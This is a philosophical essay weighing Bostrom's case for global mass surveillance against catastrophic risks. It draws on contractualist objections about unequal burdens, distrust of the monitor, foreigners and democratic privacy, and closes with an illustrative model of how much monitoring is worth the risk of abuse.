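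The system's software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and names until investigators need them. Both software and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the full range of ways a government could use the system.

Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year, monitoring the entire world would take less than 1% of world GDP. That is about $1.1 trillion a year for 8 billion people. He uses the $140 as an illustration and does not estimate the real cost of such a system. He adds that at this price it would plausibly save money, because it could nearly eliminate many kinds of crime and so reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. Critics of monitoring use the term function creep for the gradual use of a system for purposes other than the one that justified it. Bostrom's savings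 assume such a use from the start, because they come from fighting ordinary crime with a system built to prevent mass destruction.

Monitoring might turn out to be milder than what a frightened society would otherwise do. Bostrom expects that after a few great cities had been lost, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners. He suggests that making suspects wear monitoring tags could replace some of this imprisonment.

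### What Bostrom claims

*Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, an article in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, reported on a TED talk that Bostrom gave in Vancouver in 2019. He told the newspaper that his work "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He conceded to Chris Anderson, the head of TED, that mass surveillance and global governance have "huge downsides".

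He argues that without extremely effective preventive policing and global governance, civilization has no general ability to survive whatever it might invent. In his view, this is a reason to develop both, with a strength roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He regards its truth as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He does not say whether the reasons for monitoring outweigh the reasons against it. He says little about the reasons against it because they are already well known, and warns readers not to take his brevity as a sign that they are weak.

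A proportional response depends on the type of threat, because the hypothesis covers wars and accidents as well as attacks by individuals. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that the world is vulnerable, but only a 10% chance of a Type-1 vulnerability, should mostly use the lower figure when deciding about monitoring citizens. She should reduce it further if she doubts that monitoring would work.

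The benefit also depends on whose interests count. Suppose each year has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that kills 15% of humanity. One person's chance of dying in such a disaster that year is about 1 in 67,000, and she could reasonably decide that this is too small to justify wearing a camera for life. Yet over 10,000 years there is a 63% chance of at least one such disaster. Self-interested people alive now would therefore agree to less monitoring than people who also care about future generations. The classical contract, which appeals to what each party gains, has trouble accounting for people who do not exist yet.

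Bostrom limits his case to the capacity to suppress activities that "a very large supermajority of the population" very strongly disapproves of. Building bombs to destroy cities qualifies, while attending a protest march normally doesn't. But this limits only how the monitor may use information, not what it collects. The freedom tag records the march as well as the bomb factory, because the software must analyze a recording to tell them apart. The limit also gives little protection to people whose harmless habits nearly everyone else detests.

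### Building the system before it is needed

Bostrom argues that if we wait until a real danger appears before building a surveillance system, there may not be enough time. A biology laboratory might publish a result, and a blogger might then explain how anybody could use it for mass murder. The authorities would have days or perhaps hours to act, but a reliable monitoring system would take many years to build. He also doubts that governments would cooperate in time. During the Cold War, all sides accepted that a nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of effort achieved only limited disarmament.

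He therefore considers building the system in advance and keeping most of it on standby. He admits that this too carries risks and quotes the policy analyst Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory cameras in every home that the police could switch on only with a warrant. Officials might follow the rules scrupulously for many years, but the system would be "difficult to dismantle" and too powerful a tool if people who wanted to use it against the public gained control of it. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism".

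Besides suggesting technical safeguards, he gives two replies. The first is that a well-meant system built calmly might keep a country from building a worse one in a panic. The second is that the protection might be worth the risk even if the system did make totalitarianism more likely. The first reply holds only if the calmly built system is safer and a panicking government would leave its safeguards alone. Such a government may find it easier to remove the safeguards from an existing system than to build a new one.

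Standby monitoring also protects people less than continuous monitoring does. It helps only if the authorities learn of the danger before the first attacker acts. If he discovers the method himself and tells nobody, the cameras will still be off, and only monitoring that was already running could catch him.

Citizens who agree to a standby system can't fully inspect what they are agreeing to. They may know and trust the government that builds it, but they don't know who will be in power when someone switches it on.

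### Is there a moral right to privacy?

Bostrom treats privacy as one consideration to weigh against others, while Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu deny that people have a moral right to it. In their 2012 book *Unfit for the Future*, they argued that human moral psychology is not equipped for the problems people now face. According to Andersson's *Moral enhancement won't work* (2014), the threats they discuss include global warming, weapons of mass destruction, terrorists and liberal democracy. As a remedy, Persson and Savulescu proposed moral enhancement, which could include using drugs or genetic changes to make people behave better.

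In *The Impossibility of a Moral Right to Privacy*, Persson and Savulescu (2022) argue that there is no moral right to privacy, which they define narrowly as a right that other people not acquire true beliefs about you that you keep for yourself and a chosen few. They argue that acquiring a belief is something that happens to a person, much like feeling an emotion. Someone whose eyes are open can't help seeing what is in front of her. People can have duties only about things they control, so they can't have a duty not to acquire a belief. If Persson and Savulescu are right, the argument for monitoring no longer has to show that citizens would agree to give up this right, because they never had it. But people can still have duties about how they get information and what they do with it.

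Persson and Savulescu also ask readers to imagine an all-knowing, morally perfect God. If people had a right to privacy, this God would violate it constantly and so would not be perfect. Since the idea of such a God seems consistent, they conclude that people have no right to privacy.

Jan Christoph Bublitz criticized the book in *Neuroethics* in 2019. Persson and Savulescu set out his objections and replied to them in the same issue, in *The Irrelevance of a Moral Right to Privacy for Biomedical Moral Enhancement*. Bublitz's counterexamples were stalking, which many legal systems prohibit, and gawking at a woman who through misfortune lies naked and helpless in the street. He also argued that anyone who accepts property rights should accept rights to one's own person, including privacy of the mind.

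Persson and Savulescu answer that the gawker does wrong by exploiting the woman's misfortune, not by learning what she looks like. They say that nobody has a right not to be followed for a short time, and that it would be odd if such a right arose merely because time passed. They would still let the state outlaw stalking, because a person who goes to so much trouble probably plans to do something his victim would not consent to. In general, they accept that there may be good grounds for legal rights to privacy, such as the common good.

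Their point about time is unconvincing. A guest can stay for an hour without wronging his host, but he wrongs her if he refuses to leave for a year. She had a right to her house all along, though it took time for him to violate it. Similarly, a right against being followed could exist from the first minute, even if a short walk behind someone doesn't violate it.

The argument about God has problems too. In *God and the Possibility of a Moral Right to Privacy*, Lundgren (2025) replies that people may have a right to privacy only against other people. He adds that if God could choose not to know something, a perfectly good God would look only when something more important overrode the right. The argument would show at most that the right can be overridden, which hardly anyone disputes.

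Some of this disagreement is about words. Bublitz takes the right to privacy to be a right against "the unlicensed collection and use of private information", and Persson and Savulescu agree that both the means of collection and the use can wrong people. Their argument therefore supports mass monitoring much less than it first seems to. To learn what its citizens are doing, a state has to hang cameras around their necks, intercept their messages or enter their homes, and all of these actions need a justification even if privacy is not a right. Their view would make a difference if the state had already obtained the information innocently and an official merely read it. Königs thinks that even a virtuous official who listens to private conversations wrongs the speakers, while Persson and Savulescu would have to say that the mere listening does not.

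### How many people want mass destruction?

Some of Bostrom's critics think the number of dangerous people is much smaller than he fears. Most terrorists want something other than destruction, and governments can sometimes negotiate with them. People who want to end the world for its own sake are rarer, and they are likely to have fewer allies and less skill than a large political movement. Although causing terrible harm already looks feasible, catastrophes of this size have not happened.

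Bostrom's counterexamples are the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, which both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. Attackers need less skill as the technology becomes easier to use, so the incompetence of past attackers is of limited reassurance.

Bostrom also argues that the exact size of the apocalyptic residual matters less than one might expect. Nobody knows whether it would take one attacker or thousands to devastate civilization with a technology that doesn't exist yet. He suggests treating each tenfold range as about equally likely, so the number needed is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100. The chance that a given number of attackers is enough then rises with the logarithm of that number. He estimates that halving the residual would reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%. The table applies the same assumption to other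 numbers, taking the risk from 8,000 people as 100%.

| People willing to attack | Risk compared with 8,000 people |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100% |
| 4,000 | 92% |
| 800 | 74% |
| 80 | 49% |
| 8 | 23% |

On this assumption, the danger is still about half as great if the critics are right that there are only 80 such people in the world. But this result depends on a fair chance that one attacker, or a handful, would be enough to devastate civilization. If every realistic weapon destroys one city at a time, that would take hundreds of attackers, and 80 people could not do it. The number of would-be attackers therefore matters much more for bombs than for pathogens.

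The lack of catastrophes so far is weaker evidence of future safety than it looks, since a civilization may have survived only because it hasn't yet learned how to destroy itself. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants have never seen a fire, since carbon dioxide normally puts fires out. Once they understand enough chemistry, one of them could use a little oxygen and an intense spark to start a fire that spreads across the planet. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, but his point doesn't depend on the details.

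Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", the idea that such ruinous capabilities are extremely unlikely to arise even if governance stays much as it is now. He implicitly believed this for most of his life but now doubts it. He also points out that nobody can test the vulnerable world hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns all possible future technologies. Estimates of its probability will therefore still depend partly on judgement, and so will the strength of Bostrom's reason for monitoring.

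### Would narrower measures be enough?

In the forum post *Is some kind of minimally-invasive mass surveillance required for catastrophic risk prevention?*, Leong (2020) suggested a system that monitors everyone but ignores everything except very large threats. An information-science student replied that governments would soon lobby to use it against conventional terrorism too, and that people would feel watched however strong the guarantees were. She preferred targeted records like those American gun dealers keep, and proposed similar ones for companies that sell DNA equipment. Leong agreed that such a system would be terrifying, but worried that not having one would be even more terrifying once one person could kill tens of thousands or even millions.

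Narrow measures work when an attacker has to pass through a bottleneck, such as a supplier, a laboratory or years of training. Screening DNA orders relies on such a bottleneck. Bostrom recommends starting with such measures, including background checks for some laboratory workers and better tracking of key materials. He would also have a few closely monitored firms make DNA to order, rather than let anyone buy a machine and make it at home. But he objects that these measures cover only some of the possible dangers and may not work for long. They would be useless against a bomb made of glass, metal and a battery. The student admitted that record-keeping would also fail against cyberweapons, which people can develop on any computer.

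Narrow measures are easier to justify as an agreement. A virologist who takes a job that requires background checks has actually consented to them, and someone who objects can choose other work. People would have no such choice about the freedom tag, because everyone would have to wear it.

Another alternative is to protect the potential victims. Good vaccines and masks might stop an engineered pandemic without anyone watching the population. Such defences fail or come too late against a Type-1 vulnerability by definition, but we can't infer from the definition how often real technologies will fit it. Some critics would speed up technology in general so that antidotes arrive sooner. But even if scientists invented a pathogen and its vaccine on the same day, the attacker could easily win, because the pathogen needs to be released only once while the vaccine has to reach billions of people.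 Bostrom prefers to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, where people can tell which is which.

### Could the monitor cause a catastrophe?

A worldwide monitor would itself be one of the most dangerous institutions ever built. Governments have killed enormous numbers of their own citizens without anything like a freedom tag, but their victims could sometimes hide, organize or escape abroad. A universal system would make all three impossible. Bostrom concedes that if a pernicious ideology or special interest captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress".

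This could happen even if the people in charge were not cruel. To prevent disasters for centuries, the monitor would have to stay in power that long, so it would have a reason to treat its opponents as a threat to humanity. It would also have a reason to hold back technologies that might weaken it, including some that would protect people. Bostrom mentions that a global authority might keep its own nuclear weapons to stop any state from breaking away.

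The monitor's staff are a danger too. If one person in a thousand worldwide worked for it, it would employ 8 million people. If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, about eight of those employees would too. There might well be more, because someone who wants to do great harm has a strong reason to apply for the job.

One reply is that the monitoring could be temporary. If humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period, it could accept strict monitoring until better defences exist. But that requires a dependable way to take monitoring powers back from people well placed to keep them, and Bostrom doesn't offer one.

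Nielsen thinks it is "not at all clear any benefit is worth the cost", and he suspects there are alternatives. Even so, he asks whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic risks while leaving everyone at least as free as they are today. By "provably" he means very strong guarantees, only some of them mathematical. He finds it encouraging that most existing systems were designed with little outside oversight, because this suggests nobody has tried some obvious improvements.

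Nielsen also notes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about the typical citizen, yet it seems to do people little harm. This shows that an organization can hold a lot of information without becoming a tyranny. But, as he says, Apple has no power of life and death over him. It also answers to courts, and its customers can switch to a competitor's phone. A monitor that had to cover everyone in the world would have no competitors, and nobody could leave it.

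## Who could reasonably refuse the bargain?

In the example of the hundred citizens, monitoring cost everyone 1 unit of privacy and brought everyone 5 units of security. Suppose instead that officials stop and question ten of the citizens so often that each loses 8 units, while the other 90 lose only 0.5 each. The average net gain falls only slightly, from 4 to 3.75. But each of the ten is now 3 units worse off than with no monitoring at all, so the average gain is no reason for them to sign.

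The philosopher T. M. Scanlon has a test for deciding when such an objection succeeds. As he restates it in *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025), an action is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. The person who rejects it must also be looking for principles that others could not reasonably reject. Scanlon named this view contractualism and now somewhat regrets the name, because the test depends on the reasons people have for and against living under a principle, not on anyone's agreement, real or imagined.

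Scanlon's test excludes purely selfish refusals. Gerald Gaus holds that every citizen must have sufficient reason, by his own standards, to prefer a rule to having no rule. Scanlon objects that one person who thinks the needy are undeserving could then block a duty to help them. Someone who cared nothing for his neighbours' safety could block a monitoring law in the same way. Under Scanlon's test, he would have to take account of the people who might die without the law.

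Himma applied the test to his own ranking of security above privacy and concluded that nobody could reasonably reject a principle that treats serious threats to health and safety as more important than comparable threats to informational privacy. He may be right, but few people who refuse monitoring claim that their secrets matter more than someone's life. They are more likely to object that they bear too much of the burden, or that they have good reason to fear the people watching them.

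### A minority's liberty and a majority's safety

After the attacks of September 2001, American politicians called for a "new balance" between liberty and security. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron replied in a 2003 article, *Security and Liberty: The Image of Balance*, that talk of balancing hides the question of whose liberty is at stake. Meisels (2005), in *How Terrorism Upsets Liberty*, quotes Waldron's warning that such a proposal may in effect "trade off the liberties of the few against the security of the majority".

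Waldron developed the point in a later review for The New York Review of Books. A driver who wears a seat belt gives up a little freedom and gets the safety herself. Airport security is similar, since every passenger goes through it and is safer as a result. But when a passenger complains about some Muslim men who prayed before boarding, and the airline removes them from the flight, the men lose liberty and the other passengers get whatever safety there is.

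The minority may lose safety too. On July 22, 2005, police in London shot dead Jean Charles de Menezes, an innocent Brazilian electrician, after mistaking him for a terrorist suspect they had been watching. Waldron points out that Britain's anti-terrorist measures made Menezes radically less safe. A government that reports only the change in the average citizen's safety leaves out losses like his.

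Sætra counted the fear of an attack as a loss of security, which makes the problem harder. Waldron, in *Safety and security*, agrees that fear matters even when it is out of proportion to the danger. He asks readers to suppose that many Americans in 2006 were as afraid of terrorism as would have been rational in Israel, where attacks were more frequent. It would seem condescending for their government to ignore the fear. But it might be that nothing would calm them except locking up every young Muslim man in their cities. Relief from an exaggerated fear is a real benefit, but it is a poor reason to imprison an innocent man. Under Scanlon's test, it seems clear that he could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it.

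Meisels accepts that balance is the wrong image and proposes a social contract instead. She argues that people enter the contract for safety, because they cannot enjoy liberty without it. This explains why citizens would give up some liberty, but not why a few of them should give up most of it. Unequal burdens are harder to justify under a contract than under a balance, because every party to a contract needs a reason to sign.

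A better reply is to share the burden. Lever (2015), in *Democracy, Privacy and Security*, argues that racial profiling is much harder to justify than random or universal searches, because profiling mainly burdens a group that is already disadvantaged and is likely to worsen prejudice against that group. Universal collection may still burden people unequally, for example if a monitor collects everyone's telephone records but its analysts mostly open those of one ethnic group. The rules therefore have to cover access and use as well as collection.

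The majority could also compensate the people who lose most. In the example, each of the 90 could give up about 0.33 units, which would provide 3 units for each of the ten and still leave each of the 90 more than 4 units ahead. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* examines when people could justify to one another routine activities that benefit society but put some of its members at risk. Monitoring is routine because it goes on for years and keeps producing new mistakes. But people can claim compensation only if they find out what happened to them, which secret monitoring often prevents, and no payment could have compensated Menezes for his death.

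### Before and after the victims are known

Whether a few people can reasonably refuse may depend on when they are asked. Suppose a country of a million people can get the same protection in two ways. It can watch everyone lightly, which harms each person by 1 unit, or it can carry out harsh investigations that will ruin 1,000 innocent people, harming each of them by 500 units.

| | Watch everyone lightly | Investigate harshly |
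|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Each person's expected loss beforehand, if all run the same risk | 1 | 0.5 |
| Largest loss to any one person afterwards | 1 | 500 |
| Expected loss for each member of a minority of 100,000, if all the victims come from it | 1 | 5 |

If everyone runs the same risk, each person has reason beforehand to choose the harsh investigations, since a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 500 is better than a certain loss of 1. Afterwards, each of the 1,000 people who lost 500 can complain that she did so to save others from losing 1 each. *Ex ante* contractualists compare people's prospects, while *ex post* contractualists compare outcomes.

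Rüger recommends an amended *ex post* version and argues against the *ex ante* version defended by the philosopher Johann Frick, partly because Frick's version gives identified people priority over unidentified ones. That priority is strange when applied to monitoring. Suppose software has already chosen the 1,000 people, but nobody has opened the file. It is hard to believe that their objection becomes a thousand times stronger when an official reads their names.

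This dispute makes little difference for profiling. If all the victims come from a minority of 100,000, each member has a 1-in-100 chance of being ruined and an expected loss of 5. Members of the minority can therefore object before anyone knows which of them will suffer, and the victims can object afterwards.

Neither version forbids every scheme that ruins a few people by mistake. The 1,000 have a strong objection here because a gentler scheme would protect the country just as well. If harsh investigations were the only way to stop an attack that would kill many thousands, the potential victims of the attack could object even more strongly to a rule forbidding such investigations.

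The opposite case is a programme that takes a little privacy from millions of people to save a few lives. Scanlon used to compare only the strongest individual objection on each side. On that view, no number of small privacy losses could outweigh a death, so a state could watch everyone lightly to save one person. He now thinks this was a mistake because it ignores most people's reasons. If a rescuer can save either one stranger or five, the one person's reason to be saved offsets that of one of the five, and the other four people's reasons favour saving the five.

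This works when the losses are equal, but Scanlon has no general account of when many small losses outweigh a large one. He thinks some small losses don't count at all. In one of his examples, a technician at a television station is in great pain, and helping him would mean interrupting a match, but the number of viewers makes no difference to whether he should be helped.

A loss of privacy is probably more serious than missing part of a match. Scanlon says people have reason to want justified confidence that others will not intrude on their private lives, as well as freedom from the intrusions themselves. A citizen can lose that confidence even if no official ever looks at her file. Waldron similarly argues that people who merely happen to survive are not secure, because they need an assurance of safety to make plans. Privacy and security therefore both include peace of mind, so a scheme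 that replaces people's fear of attackers with fear of the police may benefit them little.

Scanlon also distinguishes a choice a person makes for herself from a rule she would impose on everyone. Two people might reasonably disagree about how much privacy to exchange for safety, so one person's acceptance of the trade doesn't settle whether the state may impose it on the other. But when they face the same danger, the state can't give each of them what they want. If it refuses to monitor anyone, the person who wanted more protection has to live with the other's choice.

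### People with reason to distrust the monitor

In the 1950s Alabama demanded the membership list of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), which was campaigning against racial segregation. The state relied on a law meant to hold business associations responsible for damage they caused. According to Lever, the state's real purpose was to obstruct the civil rights movement. In 1958 the US Supreme Court accepted that a state may hold associations to account, but ruled that Alabama could do so with the names of the NAACP's leaders, without those of its ordinary members.

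A member could want her name kept off that list without believing that privacy mattered more than safety. In Alabama at that time, she could lose her job or be attacked if the wrong people learned her name. Privacy was part of her security, and the body that offered to protect the public was one of the dangers she faced. The American abuses that Moore recounts, including the internment of Japanese Americans, give other groups similar reasons for distrust.

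The danger is greatest when the purpose of surveillance is vague. Waldron cites a 1972 case in which the Supreme Court warned of the "inherent vagueness of the domestic security concept" and of the temptation to monitor political dissent. If officials may collect whatever bears on "security", they can treat a protest movement as a threat without openly breaking any rule.

A defender of monitoring could reply that institutions change. The officials who abused their powers may be long dead, and the law may now forbid what they did. The distrustful group may also need protection more than most, because violent extremists often attack minorities. And if the state exempted everyone who distrusted it, an attacker could avoid monitoring by claiming to distrust it too.

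These are good reasons not to let people opt out just by saying they distrust the monitor, but they don't show that the distrust is mistaken. A group has good grounds for distrust if the same agency still has the same powers and nobody has made it answer for what it did. The majority's own experience cannot settle the matter, nor can a survey in which most people say they trust the government, because the monitor may treat a minority badly while treating most people well.

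Lever would require the state to show publicly that a sacrifice by one group is necessary to prevent greater harm to another, and to discuss the alternatives. She is sceptical of Sir David Omand's ethical guidelines for surveillance, which include good motives, proportionate methods and a reasonable prospect of success. She thinks such rules may help officials use a power properly but don't establish whether the state should have it. Good motives would do little to reassure an NAACP member if the list stayed on file until someone with worse motives took office.

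### People outside the agreement

Foreigners are easy to leave out of the calculation. The law professor David Cole, whose work Waldron discusses, described in *Their Liberties, Our Security* how the US Justice Department detained thousands of young Arab and Muslim men living in the country in 2001 and 2002. The department also lengthened the time it could hold and question noncitizens before charging or releasing them. Citizens could avoid the hard choice between liberty and security by giving up the liberty of people who couldn't vote.

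A foreign resident is partly inside the agreement. She lives under the state's protection, which Locke counted as tacit consent to its laws. This gives her some reason to accept the same monitoring as her neighbours, but not more. Since she usually can't vote, she has fewer ways to resist additional monitoring.

Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer, was barely a party to the bargain. He was changing planes in New York in September 2002 when American officials detained him on suspicion of links to al-Qaeda. They sent him to Syria, where the authorities imprisoned him for a year and tortured him. He was innocent. No version of the bargain could have given him a reason to accept this for the sake of other people's safety.

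Most foreigners whom a state watches never enter its territory. Section 702, for example, is an American surveillance law aimed at foreigners abroad. On the scale used for the hundred citizens, such a person loses 1 unit of privacy and may gain nothing. A Dutch engineer who encrypts her messages to keep an American agency out was never part of the American social contract, so she isn't free-riding on it or breaking a promise to anyone.

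*Moral Concerns with Cyberespionage* treats electronic spying as one of the actions states take for national security, and reciprocity is among its themes. One might argue from reciprocity that people in each country benefit from their own government's spying, so they can't complain when other governments do the same. This argument has some force between countries with similar powers, but much less for citizens of a small state with no global spying agency, or of a dictatorship they never chose and that uses its spies against them.

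Scanlon's test provides a better defence because it doesn't depend on membership. The Dutch engineer's reasons count as much as an American's, and so do those of anyone the monitoring might save. If a narrow search could stop an engineered pandemic, she would benefit too, and she would struggle to reject a principle that allowed it. She could easily reject one that let a foreign state read her messages to gain an advantage in trade talks. Foreigners can deny that the contract binds them, but they can't reasonably object to every kind of monitoring. A state that watches them needs a reason that takes their interests into account, so it can't justify the monitoring just by saying that they aren't its citizens.

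### Privacy as part of democracy

Lever's main argument applies even to a monitor that treats everyone equally. In a democracy, she says, citizens are entitled to take part in government as equals, and they need some privacy to do it. The secret ballot is the most familiar example. Citizens also need to be able to think about politics alone or discuss it in confidence with people they trust. She therefore rejects Himma's ranking of security above privacy. She adds that people sometimes risk their lives to keep a confidence, and that this may be admirable.

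The secret ballot shows how trading privacy for security differs from an ordinary trade. Suppose the police could identify a few violent extremists by finding out who voted for a certain party. Opening the ballots might make people slightly safer, but even if most voters had nothing to hide, it would damage the election, because some people would vote differently if they knew the police would read their ballots.

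This is a serious difficulty for the social-contract argument in particular. Locke's citizens may dismiss a government that betrays their trust, but to do that peacefully, they have to meet, criticize officials, talk to journalists and plan a campaign before the government knows who they are. If monitoring makes this too dangerous, they can no longer withdraw their consent, even if the bargain was reasonable when they made it. The fact that they haven't withdrawn it is then no longer evidence that they still agree.

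Monitoring can have some of this effect without being brutal. Guelke, in *Privacy and the Defence of Democracy*, argues that fear of exposure can keep people from joining groups. A conservative who learns about a neighbour's sex life might stop working with that neighbour to save the local hospital. Guelke thinks people may withdraw from public life merely because they believe their private information could leak. Location records carry a more direct risk. Macnish and Henschke (2023), in *The Ethics of Surveillance in Times of Emergency*, warn that data from contact-tracing apps could reveal gatherings and help governments track activists.

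One reply is that a democracy can't function if people are too frightened to vote or attend a meeting. Lever accepts that the state must protect people and that the police can't ignore the internet, but she doesn't think the police should be free to watch every public discussion online without special justification. She compares such monitoring to placing unidentified officers in health clinics, where people might be picking up leaflets about sexually transmitted diseases.

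The scope of her objection depends on what the monitor records. The government would learn almost nothing about its opponents from a register of people who buy bomb-making chemicals, but Bostrom's freedom tag would record every private conversation in which those opponents planned to replace the government. Whatever safeguards the tag had, the opposition would have to trust the government's own system to keep their plans from the government. A citizen could therefore reasonably reject the tag, even in an equal and well-intentioned scheme, unless she had strong evidence that rulers couldn't use it against their opponents.

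### When there is nothing to trade

Everything so far assumes that giving up privacy makes someone safer, which may be false. Schneier (2011), in *Julian Sanchez on Balancing Privacy and Security*, quotes Sanchez's complaint that people who picture privacy and security on a pair of scales tend to assume that less of one must mean more of the other. Sanchez thinks this helps explain the appeal of "security theater", measures that make people feel safer without protecting them. He accepts that real trade-offs sometimes exist.

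An essay from the Hoover Institution goes further and argues that in the vast majority of circumstances liberty and security are preconditions of each other. Himma himself accepts that the value of privacy depends on security when he says that privacy has little value to someone who is afraid to leave her house. The NAACP case shows that security can also depend on privacy, because the organization's members needed privacy to be safe.

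Monitoring can also make a society less safe by alienating people whose help it needs. Guelke says that disproportionate measures eroded support for the police among Catholics in Northern Ireland, and that many people report the same among Muslims in Britain. In *Less Safe, Less Free*, Cole and his fellow law professor Jules Lobel make a similar case against American policy after 2001. They describe a small circle of committed terrorists inside a larger one of angry young men who might join them. An arrest that removes one terrorist but drives three others to join leaves two more than before.

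Cole and Lobel also examined the government's claim to have charged 401 people with terrorism-related offences, and found that many of the charges were for ordinary immigration violations or false statements on forms. This undermines the government's evidence of success, but it doesn't prove that the policy made attacks more likely. Waldron points out that the United States had suffered almost no successful attacks since September 2001, which was awkward for critics who said the danger was growing. The lack of attacks didn't vindicate the government either, since there might have been just as few without its policies. Cole and Lobel's argument also covers detention and torture, which are likely to provoke much more anger than a database.

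The claim that privacy and security rise and fall together is most convincing as a comparison between whole societies. People in a stable democracy usually have far more of both than people in a civil war. But a single measure within a stable democracy can still trade one for the other. Requiring a passport to buy ammonium nitrate is a small trade of this kind, because a farmer loses a little privacy and a bomber may lose his easiest source of explosives.

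There is no trade if the measure doesn't help to find attackers, or if it harms people's safety at least as much as it protects it. The harm may come from leaks, official abuse or lost cooperation. Waldron's question about distribution applies here too, because the same measure can increase security for most people and reduce it for a minority.

### Which refusals defeat the argument?

If the state can change the scheme to meet an objection and still protect people, the objection adds a condition to the bargain rather than defeating it. Objections to unequal burdens can usually be met, since the state can often watch people more evenly or compensate those who lose most. If it can do neither, the minority who bear the heavier burden may refuse, unless the alternative is even worse for someone else. Well-founded distrust of the monitor also adds a condition if an independent body can restrain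 the monitor and those who distrust it can see that body doing so. Otherwise they are right to refuse, however much everyone else trusts the monitor.

When a measure makes nobody safer, refusal defeats the argument completely, because people get nothing in return for their privacy. Foreigners' refusal defeats the claim that the contract binds them, though a state may still be able to justify some monitoring to them. Lever's objection allows for narrow monitoring but defeats the case for any scheme under which citizens can no longer organize against the monitor.

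The conditions can also conflict. The simplest way to be fair to a minority is to watch everyone, but this leaves the opposition fewer places to meet unobserved. Exempting political meetings and newspapers would protect the opposition but give an attacker somewhere to hide. The European chemical rules largely avoid this problem because they apply to buyers of every background and record little besides purchases of a few substances. But a monitor looking for a bomb made of glass, metal and a battery would have to look almost everywhere.

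## How much monitoring is worth accepting from a monitor that might abuse it?

The bargain among the hundred citizens assumed that the monitor would take only as much privacy as they had agreed to give. Without that assumption, the citizens also have to decide how much monitoring to allow. One of them might let an agency log her fertilizer purchases but refuse to let it film her all day. The model below illustrates how her answer could depend on the danger and on the monitor. Its numbers are not measurements, and different numbers would give different answers.

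### A model with invented numbers

The model uses four quantities:

- *m* is the level of monitoring, from 0 (none) to 1 (something like Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon).
- *p* is the chance of a catastrophe each year if there is no monitoring.
- *L* is the loss if the catastrophe happens.
- *q* is the chance each year that the monitor abuses its powers.

Monitoring at level *m* prevents a share √*m* of the catastrophe risk. The square root means that the first steps help most, so a quarter of full monitoring prevents half of the risk. Lost privacy costs 0.1*m* a year. An abuse costs 200*m*², on the assumption that a monitor with twice as much information can do more than twice as much harm, for example by matching people's messages to their movements. Therefore:

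net yearly benefit = *pL*√*m* − 0.1*m* − 200*qm*²

Suppose that *p* is 0.001 a year and *L* is 1,000. Without monitoring, society loses an average of 1 unit a year to catastrophes, ten times what it would lose in privacy under full monitoring. One abuse under full monitoring causes a loss of 200 units, a fifth of the loss from a catastrophe.

Full monitoring would bring a net benefit of 0.9 if the monitor never abused its powers. Each 0.1 percentage point added to *q*, the annual chance of abuse, reduces that benefit by 0.2, so full monitoring is better than none only if *q* is below 0.45%, or about one abuse in 220 years.

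| Yearly chance of abuse (*q*) | Best level of monitoring | Net benefit at that level | Net benefit of full monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.2% | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 0.45% | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.23 | 0.35 | −1.10 |
| 5% | 0.08 | 0.21 | −9.10 |

If *q* is 1%, full monitoring does net harm even though the monitor behaves well in 99 years out of 100. Partial monitoring is still worthwhile, and the best level is about 0.23. If *q* is 0.45%, full monitoring is no better than none, while a level of 0.39 brings half the benefit of a perfect monitor. Limiting the choice to full monitoring or none may therefore exclude the best option.

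A greater danger justifies more monitoring. If *p* is ten times higher, at 1% a year, full monitoring is better than none as long as *q* is below about 5%. The monitor with a *q* of 1% should then have full powers, even though it is no more trustworthy than before. If *p* is only 0.01%, full monitoring prevents an average loss of 0.1 a year, which exactly equals the loss of privacy, so even a monitor that would never abuse its powers would bring no net benefit.

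### How time compounds the danger

A small yearly chance of abuse can become a large one over time. Over 50 years, a *q* of 0.1% gives about a 5% chance of at least one abuse, and a *q* of 1% gives about 40%. The chance of a catastrophe also builds up, so time alone doesn't make monitoring less worthwhile. A change of government can, though, and Sætra points out that personal data last. Thieves may also steal the data, or someone may invent a new harmful use for them.

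Suppose citizens adopt full monitoring when *q* is 0.1%. After ten years a worse government raises *q* to 1%, and nobody can dismantle the system. Compared with no monitoring, the citizens gain 7 units and then lose 44 over 50 years, a net loss of 37. If they had limited monitoring to a level of 0.23 from the start, they would have gained about 18 units, because giving up some protection in the good years would have spared them a much larger loss later.

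### What political infrastructure changes

Courts, elections and a free press can lower *q* by making officials less likely to attempt an abuse. They can also shorten an abuse and make it easier to reverse. Suppose the loss of 200 consists of 20 units a year for ten years. If a newspaper exposes the abuse and a court ends it after two years, the loss is only 40, which reduces the expected loss as much as making abuse five times rarer would. Full monitoring is then better than none as long as *q* is below 2.25%.

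Democracies sometimes recover after sliding into autocracy. V-Dem, a research institute that rates countries' political systems, found that in 46% of the slides towards autocracy that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023, democracy broke down and was later restored. Capacity4dev's *U-turns*, a European Union summary of this work, adds that the reversal usually came within five years of the start of the slide. However, few of the autocrats in these cases could monitor their whole population.

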